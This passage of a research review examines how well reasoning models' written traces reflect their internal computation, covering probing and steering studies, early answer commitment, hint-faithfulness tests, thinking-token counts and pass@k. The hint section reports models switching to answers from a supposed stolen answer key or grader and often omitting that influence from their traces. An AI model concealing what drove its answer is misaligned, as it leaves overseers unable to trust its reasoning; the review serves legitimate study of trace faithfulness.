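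The adapted representations probably help the model solve puzzles, given the results at layer 20 and the subtraction test. Kharlapenko and colleagues call them crucial, which is too strong for effects of two or three points. But the small effects don't prove that the representations play a small role, because the changes covered at most 2,000 tokens of traces that often ran past 15,000. The model could then reread the text to rebuild what it had lost, as Gemma 4 26B did in Dai and Fan's experiment.

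### Information that a model has but doesn't use

Steering matters because researchers can often find information in activations that the model doesn't use. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave open models a long sequence of unrelated words, produced by a random walk on a hidden grid. The models' activations came to reflect the layout of the grid, with neighbouring words close together. The models usually named a valid neighbour when they only had to continue the sequence, but they struggled when asked for one a few formatting tokens later, even though the grid was just as visible in their activations.

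The researchers also asked the models to infer a rule such as "go two steps down the grid" from examples. On the smaller grid, models got about 40% right. Some got over 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so the rule itself wasn't the main obstacle. Leading reasoning models did better, but not reliably. A similarity curve like the one for QwQ-32B could therefore reflect information that has no effect on the answer, and only the steering results are evidence against this.

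The QwQ-32B study also measured how the model represents actions, not block positions. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, studied block positions in a different model, Gemma 2 9B, which they trained on BlocksWorld plans. They stopped the model partway through a plan, appended each possible next action in turn, and trained simple classifiers on the activations. The classifiers could tell legal actions from illegal ones and recover some, but not all, facts about the current state. In some of the trained models, the activations distinguished legal from illegal actions even though the probabilities assigned to those actions did not. In one variant of the training, the models also wrote out the state of the blocks after each action. But Emami and colleagues did not steer any of the models, so we don't know how much the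 models relied on this information.

### When the answer comes before the end of the trace

Once a model has settled on an answer, the rest of its trace can't be a record of how it got there. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for when this happens. They cut traces off after each sentence and made the model answer at once, to see how its answer changed along the way. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, changed its answer in only 32% of cases. When it did, it wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change.

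These averages hide large differences between tasks. The figures below are for Qwen3-4B and ignore brief changes that didn't last.

| Task | Answer changed during the trace | Tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 33% | 867 |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 77% | 1,193 |
| Writing a search query | 37% | 107 |
| Choosing a software tool | 1% | 856 |

The paper's title describes tool choice fairly well, since the model almost never changed its first choice. It fits the mathematics questions poorly, because about three quarters of the first answers changed. An unchanged answer also isn't always a decision, since a model that guesses among four options will match its final answer a quarter of the time by luck. The text after the last change may also include a check that could have found a mistake but didn't. Still, much of the later text was unnecessary.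 When a classifier stopped the model once its answer seemed settled, it saved about 500 tokens per question and reduced accuracy by less than 2%.

How closely a trace tracks the model's progress toward an answer seems to depend heavily on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from their activations partway through a trace. A second language model read the same partial trace and reported whether the text had reached an answer. On general-knowledge questions, the classifier was usually right long before the text reached an answer. On graduate-level science questions, the classifier and the second model improved at more similar rates. For R1, the average gap between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS,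 the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227.

In one example, R1 wrote that it needed to recall what the phrase "New World Order" meant and went through all four options three times, although the classifier had predicted its final answer with over 90% confidence from the start. In another, R1 first favored an answer based on Python 2, then noted that the question was about Python 3, and the classifier's prediction changed at about the same point in the trace.

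R1's answers to the general-knowledge questions offer some evidence on the disputed question of whether a written "aha" means anything. Phrases expressing backtracking, reconsideration or sudden insight were about twice as common per step in traces where the classifier had not been confident throughout, which suggests that they often accompany real uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues write that they occur "almost exclusively" in such traces, but that overstates a two-to-one difference. The researchers also found no consistent pattern in whether the phrase or the internal change came first.

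None of these experiments used puzzles. A renamed BlocksWorld problem is probably more like the hard science questions, because QwQ-32B needed thousands of tokens to work out what the actions did, and the answer is a sequence of moves that would be hard to guess.

A model's activations can also lead to the correct answer when its written steps end in a wrong one. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had two ordinary models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, write out their steps. They then copied activations from single tokens of that text into a run where the model had to answer immediately. In Llama, about 17% of the copied activations led to the correct answer, including some from texts that had ended in a wrong one. By combining the successful and unsuccessful activations for each question into one adjustment,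 they raised the accuracy of Llama's immediate answers from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it wrote out its steps.

No one could get the 85% in practice, because the researchers needed the correct answers to sort the activations. An adjustment averaged over a whole task gave no improvement. With many activations to try and only a few possible answers, some will also succeed by luck. Luck is less likely to explain success on arithmetic problems with many possible answers. In one such problem, the model's immediate answer was −40 and its written steps led to 80. After the adjustment, it wrote four short lines and gave the correct answer, 48.

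### Influences that traces leave out

Another kind of experiment changes the prompt and checks whether the trace mentions the change. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open reasoning models, first without a hint and then with one of six kinds of hint pointing to a wrong answer. For example, the hint might be a statement that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, or that it came from a stolen answer key. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced and had another language model judge whether the trace acknowledged relying on the hint. Young left one kind of hint out of this step because it only reordered the options.

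The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 influenced cases. The rate was 56.3% for QwQ-32B, 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and between 39.7% and 89.9% across all the models. It also depended on the hint:

| Hint | Influenced cases | Acknowledged in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| An expert favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Hidden data lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
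| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Acknowledgment rates were lower in a similar earlier test by Chen and colleagues (2025), which, according to Young, used the same six categories of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young attributes R1's much higher rate in the new study to more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a looser standard for acknowledgment. The rates also depend on how acknowledgment is judged. Young's overall figure of 82.6% came from combining keyword matching with a panel of three models. The exact percentages are therefore hard to interpret by themselves, but both studies found that traces often leave out something that changed the answer.

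In some of the cases counted as omissions, the model may have changed its answer for reasons unrelated to the hint, and so had nothing to acknowledge. The weakest hint, reordering the options, led to a switch in 186 of about 6,000 attempts. If unrelated switches were that common with every hint, they could account for over a quarter of the 650 cases in the first row, but only a small part of the total.

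*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself, arguing that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also notes that a trace may mention a hint while comparing answers even though the hint had no influence. The objection has some merit, because a trace that leaves out one influence may still describe the rest of the process accurately. But such a trace would omit the most important part for a reader who wants to know why the model chose a wrong answer.

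Traces still mentioned the hint far more often than final answers did. A rougher count based on keywords found references to it in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of answers. Young suggests that models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one option, which doesn't require them to give reasons.

### Is the reasoning in the text or the activations?

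Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, uses findings like these to argue that researchers should study a model's internal states first and its written trace second. The paper compares three explanations for why writing more helps:

- The reasoning takes place mainly in the activations, and the text shows only part of it.
- The reasoning takes place mainly in the text.
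- The extra computation helps, whatever form it takes.

Each explanation has evidence in its favour. Meaningless filler tokens can improve results on some tasks, which supports the third explanation. The text clearly matters when a system has to carry out the plan it has written. Wang prefers the first explanation because classifiers can often find an answer in the activations before it appears in the text, and steering the activations can change the outcome.

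A fair test has to separate the effects of the text, the activations and extra computation. Wang proposes changing the meaning of the text, changing the activations, and adding computation alone. Each of the first two changes has a control that uses the same amount of computation. In Wang's experiments with three models, methods that worked on the activations did best on school mathematics, by 1.9 points. Methods that worked on the text did best on questions where the system had to follow a written search plan, by 2.3 points, and extra computation did best on harder mathematics, by 3.4 points. No method was clearly best on programming. The paper's title is therefore much stronger than its conclusion, where Wang offers internal states as a "default working hypothesis" with exceptions.

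The QwQ-32B study doesn't settle the question, because it never changed the meaning of the text while holding the activations fixed. It may be impossible to separate meaning from activations completely, because a model's activations depend entirely on the text so far. The base model's representations converged because it was reading QwQ-32B's words.

Suppose a model writes in its trace that "attack" requires "province", "planet" and "harmony", and that afterwards the model has "pain" and no longer has "harmony". When the model reads "attack" again a thousand tokens later, it processes the word together with those earlier sentences. They shift its vector for "attack" toward the one it uses for picking up a block, which may help it choose a legal next move. The trace shows a reader some of the material the model worked with and some of the results, but not the change in the vector or how the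 model then chose the move.

Levy and colleagues describe two mistakes readers make about such text. One is to assume that it is complete. A program for the Catalan numbers could compute two numbers in each round, write down only the second, and still have enough output to continue. The other is to assume that the words mean the same to the model as to the reader. "I need to reconsider this approach" might signal something else entirely. It could also be difficult to train a model to make its traces both efficient and accurate, since the notes most useful for the next step may not be the best explanation of the previous one.

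Levy and colleagues also suggest why traces may often be readable anyway. Models learn from an enormous amount of ordinary language, in which what follows a word mostly fits its usual meaning. A private code would go against that training, so a model may tend to use words in roughly their normal sense unless something pushes it to do otherwise. They offer this only as a hypothesis, and even if it is right, a trace could still leave things out.

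## What a count of thinking tokens measures

The number of thinking tokens measures cost, because companies charge users for each token. It also measures how many extra times the network ran before it answered, since the network runs once per token. It doesn't measure what the network did in those runs, so a model that wrote 20,000 tokens didn't necessarily think harder than one that wrote 2,000. Many people read the count as effort anyway. Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that charging by the token is largely why people came to treat length as a sign of how much computation a problem needs.

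### Tokens as steps of computation

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so the number of sequential steps in one pass is fixed, however hard the problem is. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that write no intermediate text within TC⁰. This is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if their gates can take majority votes and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the size of the input.

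Intermediate tokens lift this limit. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out by how much. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, restate the main result as

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

Here $n$ is the length of the input. $\mathrm{TIME}(t(n))$ is the set of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine, the standard idealized computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. $\mathrm{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set of such problems that some transformer can solve by writing about $t(n)$ tokens. The tilde means the machine may take a little extra time.

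The left half means that a transformer can imitate the machine using about one token per step. Each token records the machine's new internal state, the symbol it wrote on its tape and the direction it moved. Before each new step, the transformer adds up all the earlier moves to find the machine's current position, then looks up the last symbol the machine wrote there.

The right half limits what $t$ tokens can compute. A transformer attends to every earlier token each time it generates a new one, so the machine needs roughly $t^2$ steps to simulate $t$ tokens. If the machine needs many more steps than that to solve a problem, $t$ tokens can't be enough.

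How much the tokens add depends on how their number grows with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a logarithmic number, which rises by a fixed amount each time the input doubles in length, adds little. A number proportional to the input's length is enough for any task that only requires keeping track of a fixed set of possible states. Following five objects through a series of swaps is one such task, because the objects have only 120 possible arrangements. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) notes that a polynomial number of tokens captures exactly P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Finding the shortest BlocksWorld plan is NP-hard, so unless P equals NP, no polynomial number of tokens is enough for every instance.

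Le and colleagues proved that even a slightly larger budget lets transformers solve new problems:

$$\mathrm{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon})$$

for any $\varepsilon > 0$ and any reasonable budget $r(n)$ of at least $n$ tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal's bounds alone imply only a much coarser result, for example that a budget of $n^9$ tokens is more powerful than one of $n$. To sharpen it, Le and colleagues supposed that a slightly larger budget added nothing. By padding inputs with blank symbols, they could then show that the next increase added nothing either, and so on up to $n^9$, which contradicts the coarse result.

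These theorems concern what some transformer could do with the right parameters. Merrill and Sabharwal note that they studied expressive power, not whether training would produce those parameters. The theorems also describe how the required number of tokens grows as inputs get longer, so we can't use them to determine whether 5,000 tokens are enough for a particular puzzle. A token count limits how much computation could have gone into an answer, but the model may have used only a small part of that amount.

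### Filler tokens

Suppose a model has 60 layers and writes 1,000 tokens. If each token depends on the one before, the result from the top layer of one pass goes into the bottom layer of the next, so a chain of dependent steps can run through as many as 60,000 layers. If the model writes 1,000 dots instead, nothing new goes into the bottom layer. The network can still do useful work in parallel at the dots, and higher layers can read what lower layers computed at earlier dots, but no chain is longer than 60 layers.

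This explains why, in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, filler could replace written steps only when the model could work on the parts of the task in parallel. Of the later experiments described above, only those with small maze-solving models found a clear benefit from irrelevant text, and that benefit may have come mainly from extra practice during training.

Two traces of 1,000 tokens can therefore involve very different amounts of sequential computation. Comparing counts between models is even less informative, because a pass through a large network involves more computation than one through a small network, and models split text into tokens differently.

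### Fewer tokens near the collapse

In the Apple study, Shojaee and colleagues found that thinking tokens first rose roughly in proportion to puzzle size, as we might expect if models adjusted their effort to the problem. The count then fell as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed. The fall was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the models had plenty of their token budget left, so the researchers inferred "an inherent compute scaling limit".

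There are at least three other explanations. One is that the models wrote less because they had stopped looking for other solutions. On large puzzles, Claude often settled on an early wrong solution. Stopping might be sensible, since extra tokens on a puzzle the model can't solve only add to the cost.

Another possibility is that the models had learned a habit about how long their traces should be. DeepSeek's training method scores each response only by comparing it with the others in its group. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they get the same reward and every score is zero, so training does nothing to encourage longer traces on problems the model never solves. Its behavior on those problems is a by-product of what it learned on easier ones. We don't know whether OpenAI and Anthropic used similar methods for o3-mini and Claude.

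Finally, the models may have abbreviated their solutions, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in Chan's rerun. A 12-disk solution takes about 40,950 tokens, so a shorter trace can't contain one complete attempt. The count on the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles therefore depends partly on whether the model tried to write the full list of moves. But abbreviation can't fully explain the rise and fall in thinking tokens, because Shojaee and colleagues report it for most combinations of three models and four puzzles, which must include puzzles with much shorter solutions.

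Reading the traces could help decide between these explanations, but the traces of o3-mini, which had the largest fall, are hidden. Experimenters could also make a model continue past the point where it would normally stop. If accuracy rose, the model had been stopping too early; otherwise, the missing tokens were not the problem.

The fall doesn't happen in every test. Berdoz and colleagues gave newer models 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels of difficulty, with 105 puzzles per level. The table compares the easiest level with the hardest.

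| Model | Solved, easiest | Tokens, easiest | Solved, hardest | Tokens, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.8% | 4,154 | 5.7% | 19,862 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.5% | 10,257 | 0.0% | 23,609 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.1% | 7,695 | 0.0% | 36,787 |
| Kimi K2 | 77.1% | 10,602 | 1.0% | 61,307 |

For all four models, the average number of tokens rose with each level of difficulty, even as accuracy fell to almost zero. Qwen3's count barely rose between the last two levels, so it might have fallen on even harder puzzles. The answer to a grid puzzle is also just a completed grid, so there is little need to abbreviate. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that an inherent limit makes reasoning models write less whenever they approach failure.

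Comparing thinking-token counts between models is misleading. GPT-5 used the fewest tokens at every difficulty level and solved the most puzzles, while Kimi K2 used about three times as many at the hardest level and solved one puzzle out of 105.

In Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' River Crossing tests, the number of thinking tokens was a better guide to difficulty than the size of the puzzle. Token use peaked at five pairs, where the model had to search, rather than at 100 pairs, where a simple routine works.

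### Trace length and search effort in mazes

Psychologists have long used response time as an indirect measure of mental work, and some now use the length of a trace the same way. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, consider this promising but warn that a longer trace need not involve more of the process a researcher wants to study. The model may just have a wordy style, or it may be justifying an answer it has already reached.

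Testing the idea properly requires an independent measure of difficulty, which mazes provide. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) measured each maze's difficulty by the number of operations the A* search algorithm needs to solve it. They trained a small model on Wilson mazes, as in the experiments described earlier, and compared the length of its traces with the length of the real A* logs.

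Valmeekam and colleagues report correlations from the same kind of comparison. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the model's traces, sorted by length, came in the same order as the A* logs, while an ordinary correlation of 1 would mean that the two lengths, plotted against each other, fell on a rising straight line.

| Test mazes | Rank correlation | Ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson (familiar) | 0.98 | 0.40 |
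| Searchformer-style (unfamiliar) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| All five types together | 0.41 | 0.01 |

On familiar mazes, the rank correlation between the length of the model's traces and the length of the searches was almost perfect. The ordinary correlation was lower, probably because a few traces ran far too long, and such outliers affect it much more than they affect the rank correlation. On Searchformer-style mazes, trace length had no relationship to search length.

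Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how much computation the problem needs. On this view, the 0.98 reflects approximate recall of similar mazes.

The comparison has a serious weakness, though, because this model solved none of the Searchformer-style mazes. An A* log ends when the search reaches the goal. A model that loses track of the search has no cue to stop, so the length of its trace can't be expected to match anything. The 0.02 shows that length is meaningless when the model fails completely, but not what happens on unfamiliar problems it can solve. Kruskal mazes would be a better test, since they were also new to the model but it solved 83.2% of them.

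The 0.98 isn't very informative either, because the model had learned to reproduce A* logs, and an accurate copy of a log has the right length. The results from models trained on swapped traces are more informative. The length of a swapped trace is unrelated to the maze it accompanies, so these models weren't trained to write more for harder mazes. They still solved at least as many Wilson mazes as the model trained on correct traces. Small models like these can evidently solve mazes without traces whose length matches the difficulty.

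Palod and colleagues also gave their model 100 grids without walls. A person can see the solution to such a grid at once, but the model solved only five, and some of its traces ran to the limit of 32,000 tokens without reaching a valid path. This is clear evidence that a model can produce a very long trace on an easy problem.

However, A* may explore many cells even on an empty grid, because every cell in the rectangle between the start and the goal lies on some shortest path and so has the same score. If the start and goal are 20 cells apart in each direction, A* may explore anywhere from about 41 cells to all 441, depending on how it breaks ties. The model was also trained only on narrow corridors. It probably failed because it had never learned to write a log for open space, and a large reasoning model with much broader training is less likely to fail this badly on an easy problem.

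### Harder questions, longer traces and wrong answers

Larger models write more on harder questions. For *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues collected 20 responses per question from each of several open reasoning models. For each model, they sorted the questions from three mathematics competitions into easy, medium and hard thirds by how often that model got them right. The models used up to about three times as many thinking tokens on the hard questions as on the easy ones.

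This way of measuring difficulty could exaggerate the effect. Wrong answers tend to have longer traces, and the hard group contains more of them by definition. But the correct answers also got longer, as these averages show:

| Model | Easy, correct | Hard, correct | Hard, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super 49B | 5,300 | 12,400 | 16,800 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4,900 | 14,400 | 15,800 |
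| QwQ-32B | 8,400 | 19,100 | 22,800 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 13,000 | 23,000 | 31,700 |

So for these models, trace length is evidence of how hard a question is. But among responses to the same question, the one with the shortest trace was right much more often than the one with the longest. The table gives the average accuracy over the three competitions.

| Model | Shortest trace | Random trace | Longest trace |
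|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The researchers left out responses that hit the token limit before the model finished thinking. Many of those were stuck in loops, so including them would probably have made the longest traces look even worse.

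The advantage of short traces over random ones is smaller and less consistent. On the 2025 AIME, QwQ-32B's shortest traces scored 66.7%, compared with 72.3% for random ones. On the hardest third of a set of graduate-level science questions, correct answers were no shorter than wrong ones, and for three of the four models they were slightly longer.

A trace may be long because the attempt was already going badly, so the link between long traces and wrong answers doesn't show that thinking longer makes models worse. In the same way, people who spend a long time in hospital are more likely to die than people who go home the next day, but mostly because they were sicker to begin with. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "however" and "hmm" as signs that the model was changing direction. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model used them 95 times on average in correct traces and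 352 times in wrong ones. Even among traces of similar length, the correct ones usually contained fewer, which suggests that the changes of direction matter more than the length.

To test whether shorter traces are better in themselves, the researchers generated ten traces for each of 1,000 questions and trained copies of Qwen2.5-32B on the shortest, the longest or a random trace for each question. The model trained on short traces averaged 57.9% on the competitions, compared with 56.3% for random traces and 56.0% for long ones. The three competitions have only 90 questions in total, so a difference of about two points is weak evidence. It is also much smaller than the gaps in the table, so most of those gaps probably arise because attempts that go well tend to be shorter.

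*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, University of Virginia and Google, 2026) found a similar pattern across eight model settings and four benchmarks. Longer responses were less accurate in 29 of the 32 combinations. All three exceptions involved GPT-OSS-120B at its low reasoning setting, which makes the model think less. At that setting, longer responses were usually more accurate. Writing more may help a model that writes very little, while a model that already writes a lot mostly adds tokens on problems it finds difficult.

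### Extra tokens and verification

Berdoz and colleagues used their graphs of claims from solved Tents puzzles to find out where the additional tokens go. For each trace, they first identified the claims that make up the solution and all the earlier claims that led to them. They then identified a second group, which they call verification: claims that follow from part of the solution but don't lead to any more of it. For example, if a model has placed all its tents and recounts the tents in each row, those counts are verification. The "verification overhead" is the size of the second group divided by the size of the first.

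Longer traces tended to have higher overhead (correlation 0.53). Berdoz and colleagues conclude that the additional tokens go mainly to verification rather than to extending the argument for the solution.

"Mainly" is too strong for this evidence. A correlation of 0.53 means that token count accounts for about 28% of the variation in overhead, but it doesn't show what share of the extra tokens went to checks. Larger puzzles may also lead to more text and more checking. The definition of verification is broad, too. If a model correctly places a tent and then makes an unproductive deduction from it, the deduction counts as verification even though the model wasn't checking anything.

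The finding is consistent with Datta and colleagues' evidence that models keep writing after they have settled on an answer. Checking can be worthwhile, but the amount of checking isn't a good guide to its value, since Qwen3-8B's checks missed most of the errors that Li and colleagues looked for.

### Deep-thinking tokens

Chen and colleagues propose counting only some of the tokens. Their idea is that an easy token is already settled in the early layers of the network, while a hard one keeps changing until late. They measure this as follows:

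1. After each layer, they apply the network's final output step to the activations. This gives the probabilities the model would assign to each possible next token if it stopped there.
2. They compare those probabilities with the ones from the last layer.
3. They find the first layer at which the difference falls below a threshold.
4. If that layer is in roughly the last 15% of the network, they count the token as a deep-thinking token.

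If $p_{t,l}$ is the set of probabilities for token $t$ after layer $l$, and $L$ is the last layer, the difference is

$$D_{t,l} = H\!\left(\frac{p_{t,L} + p_{t,l}}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_{t,L}) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_{t,l})$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. $D$ is zero when the two sets are identical, and the researchers use a threshold of 0.5. In a network with 36 layers, a token counts if it first gets below the threshold at layer 31 or later. The share of such tokens in a response is its deep-thinking ratio.

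In one example from GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while the tokens after a plus or equals sign settled late. The answer, 13, also settled late when it first appeared but earlier when the model repeated it. We would expect this pattern if the measure picks out the points where the model computes something.

To see whether the ratio predicts accuracy, the researchers collected 25 responses per question, sorted them into five groups by their ratio, and compared the groups' average accuracy. The ratio's correlation with accuracy averaged 0.687 over the 32 combinations of model setting and benchmark, compared with −0.594 for token count and 0.605 for the best of several measures of the model's confidence. The new measure was therefore only a little better than confidence. Each correlation rests on five points, so by the usual test it has to reach about 0.88 to be significant,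 and 12 of the 32 do.

Using the ratio to choose between responses to the same question is a more practical test. The researchers generated 48 responses per question and took a majority vote, either among all of them or among half. These are the results for GPT-OSS-120B at its medium setting. (HMMT is another mathematics competition, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.)

| Responses that voted | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA |
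|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% |
| Longest half | 86.7% | 86.7% | 73.3% | 73.2% |
| Shortest half | 87.3% | 88.0% | 77.3% | 73.3% |
| Half with the highest deep-thinking ratio | 94.7% | 93.3% | 80.0% | 74.7% |

The ratio was clearly more useful than length for choosing responses. The half chosen by ratio did about as well as all 48 together. Choosing this way also saved about half the tokens, because the researchers calculated the ratio from the first 50 tokens of each response and stopped the other half early.

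That shortcut makes it harder to interpret the ratio as a measure of effort. On the 2025 AIME, ratios from the first 50 tokens selected responses as well as ratios from the full text did, even though those tokens make up less than 1% of a typical response and come before most of the work. The ratio may therefore be detecting a promising start rather than how much work the model does over the whole trace.

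Accuracy is also an imperfect test of a measure of effort, since a model could work hard on a question and still get it wrong. A direct test would check whether the ratio rises with the number of steps a problem requires, which a simulator could determine for puzzles or mazes. A "deep" token doesn't take more computation, because every token goes through every layer whether its probabilities settle early or late. The network may also use the later layers of an easy token to prepare for later text, which this measure would miss. Outsiders can't calculate the ratio for closed models, because it requires the activations.

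## What pass@k measures

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Researchers first used it for code, where a program can test every candidate. It has since become the main evidence in a dispute over whether reasoning training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

### From samples to a probability

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent try, then

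$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Nobody knows $p$, so researchers draw $n$ samples and count the correct ones, $c$. They then work out what share of all possible sets of $k$ samples contains at least one correct answer:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Suppose that 2 of 10 samples are correct and $k$ is 5. There are 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10 samples, and 56 of them include neither correct sample. The second formula therefore gives an estimate of 1 − 56/252, or 78%, and its estimates are right on average. Putting the observed 20% into the first formula would give 67%, and estimates made this way are too low on average. The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its problems.

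In practice, pass@k is useful only if there is a way to identify the correct answer. A simulator can check a puzzle solution, and Lean can check a formal proof. A developer can then generate k candidates and keep one that passes, so pass@k is the success rate of that system. Someone with 100 different answers to a medical question and no way to check them benefits little from one of them being right.

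### Luck, knowledge and reliability

Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guesses at random has a 0.1% chance of being right on one try, but its chance of being right at least once is 12% over 128 tries, 64% over 1,024 and 99.97% over 8,192.

A plan with many moves is very hard to guess. A player who makes random legal moves in Tower of Hanoi with five disks would follow the 31-move solution about once in 400 trillion attempts. A model that solves this puzzle even occasionally must have learned something about how to solve it.

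A model with the right method can also gain a lot from extra attempts. If it averaged one random error per 1,000 moves, it would solve the 12-disk Tower of Hanoi 1.7% of the time, but 100 attempts would give it an 81% chance of solving the puzzle at least once. More attempts wouldn't help if it made the same mistake every time.

The only thing about a model that enters the formula is its success rate $p$, so a model that guesses and a model that knows the method but makes careless mistakes have identical curves if their success rates are the same. Pass@k therefore mixes knowledge, guessing and reliability, in proportions that depend on the task.

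### Do base models already have the ability?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one try, but as k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then generally overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128.

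The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, and tested it at several stages:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

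Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, but that it also loses some others. They consider the trained model's abilities "bounded by the base model". By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces scored higher than its base model at every k.

The drop in the table is real but gradual. When the researchers compared six training algorithms, all six trained models scored slightly above the base model on MATH-500 at k = 256, and three did on Omni-MATH. The claim that base models consistently score higher at large k therefore overstates the researchers' own results.

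In one comparison on the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. This may be weaker evidence that training added nothing than it appears. If the comparison used 1,024 samples per problem, as the main AIME tests did, random guessing would also be expected to solve about 19 problems.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that looked easy to guess, then read the traces behind the base model's correct answers to the remaining problems it solved less than 5% of the time. Five of the six clear cases had at least one trace with correct reasoning, as did 24 of 25 similar cases among school-level problems. Base models also overtook trained ones in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. So guessing doesn't explain the whole result.

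However, one of the AIME traces printed as correct contains two errors. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. In its final calculation, the base model uses 1,924 instead of 2,024 for the total number of items, and then 805 instead of 905 for another sum. The errors cancel, so it reaches the correct answer, 73. The method is sound, but a strict checker would call the trace invalid.

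The claim that a solution is "already in" the base model also has a difficulty. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a language model gives every possible sequence of tokens a probability above zero, so any model would solve every problem with unlimited tries. Yue and colleagues reply that base models succeed at realistic values of k, such as 128 or 1,024. The dispute is about how unlikely a solution must be before we say that the model lacks the ability.

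Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, studied this with much larger numbers of tries. Their main trained model was ProRL, a small model that had gone through unusually long reinforcement learning. Its starting model had already learned from R1's traces. These are some of their puzzle results:

| Puzzle | Tries | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard | 1 | 12.0% | 96.0% |
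| | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 1 | 0.0% | 88.1% |
| | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |
| Boxnet (planning how to move boxes) | 1 | 2.4% | 9.7% |
| | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1 | 4.0% | 28.0% |
| | 1,024 | 40.0% | 30.0% |

In graph colouring, the solver has to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. On the 20-point version, the starting model succeeded roughly once in 2,000 tries, while ProRL usually succeeded on the first. One success in 2,000 seems too rare to count as an ability the model already had. The results for boxnet fit Yue and colleagues' account less well, because ProRL was still well ahead after 16,384 tries.

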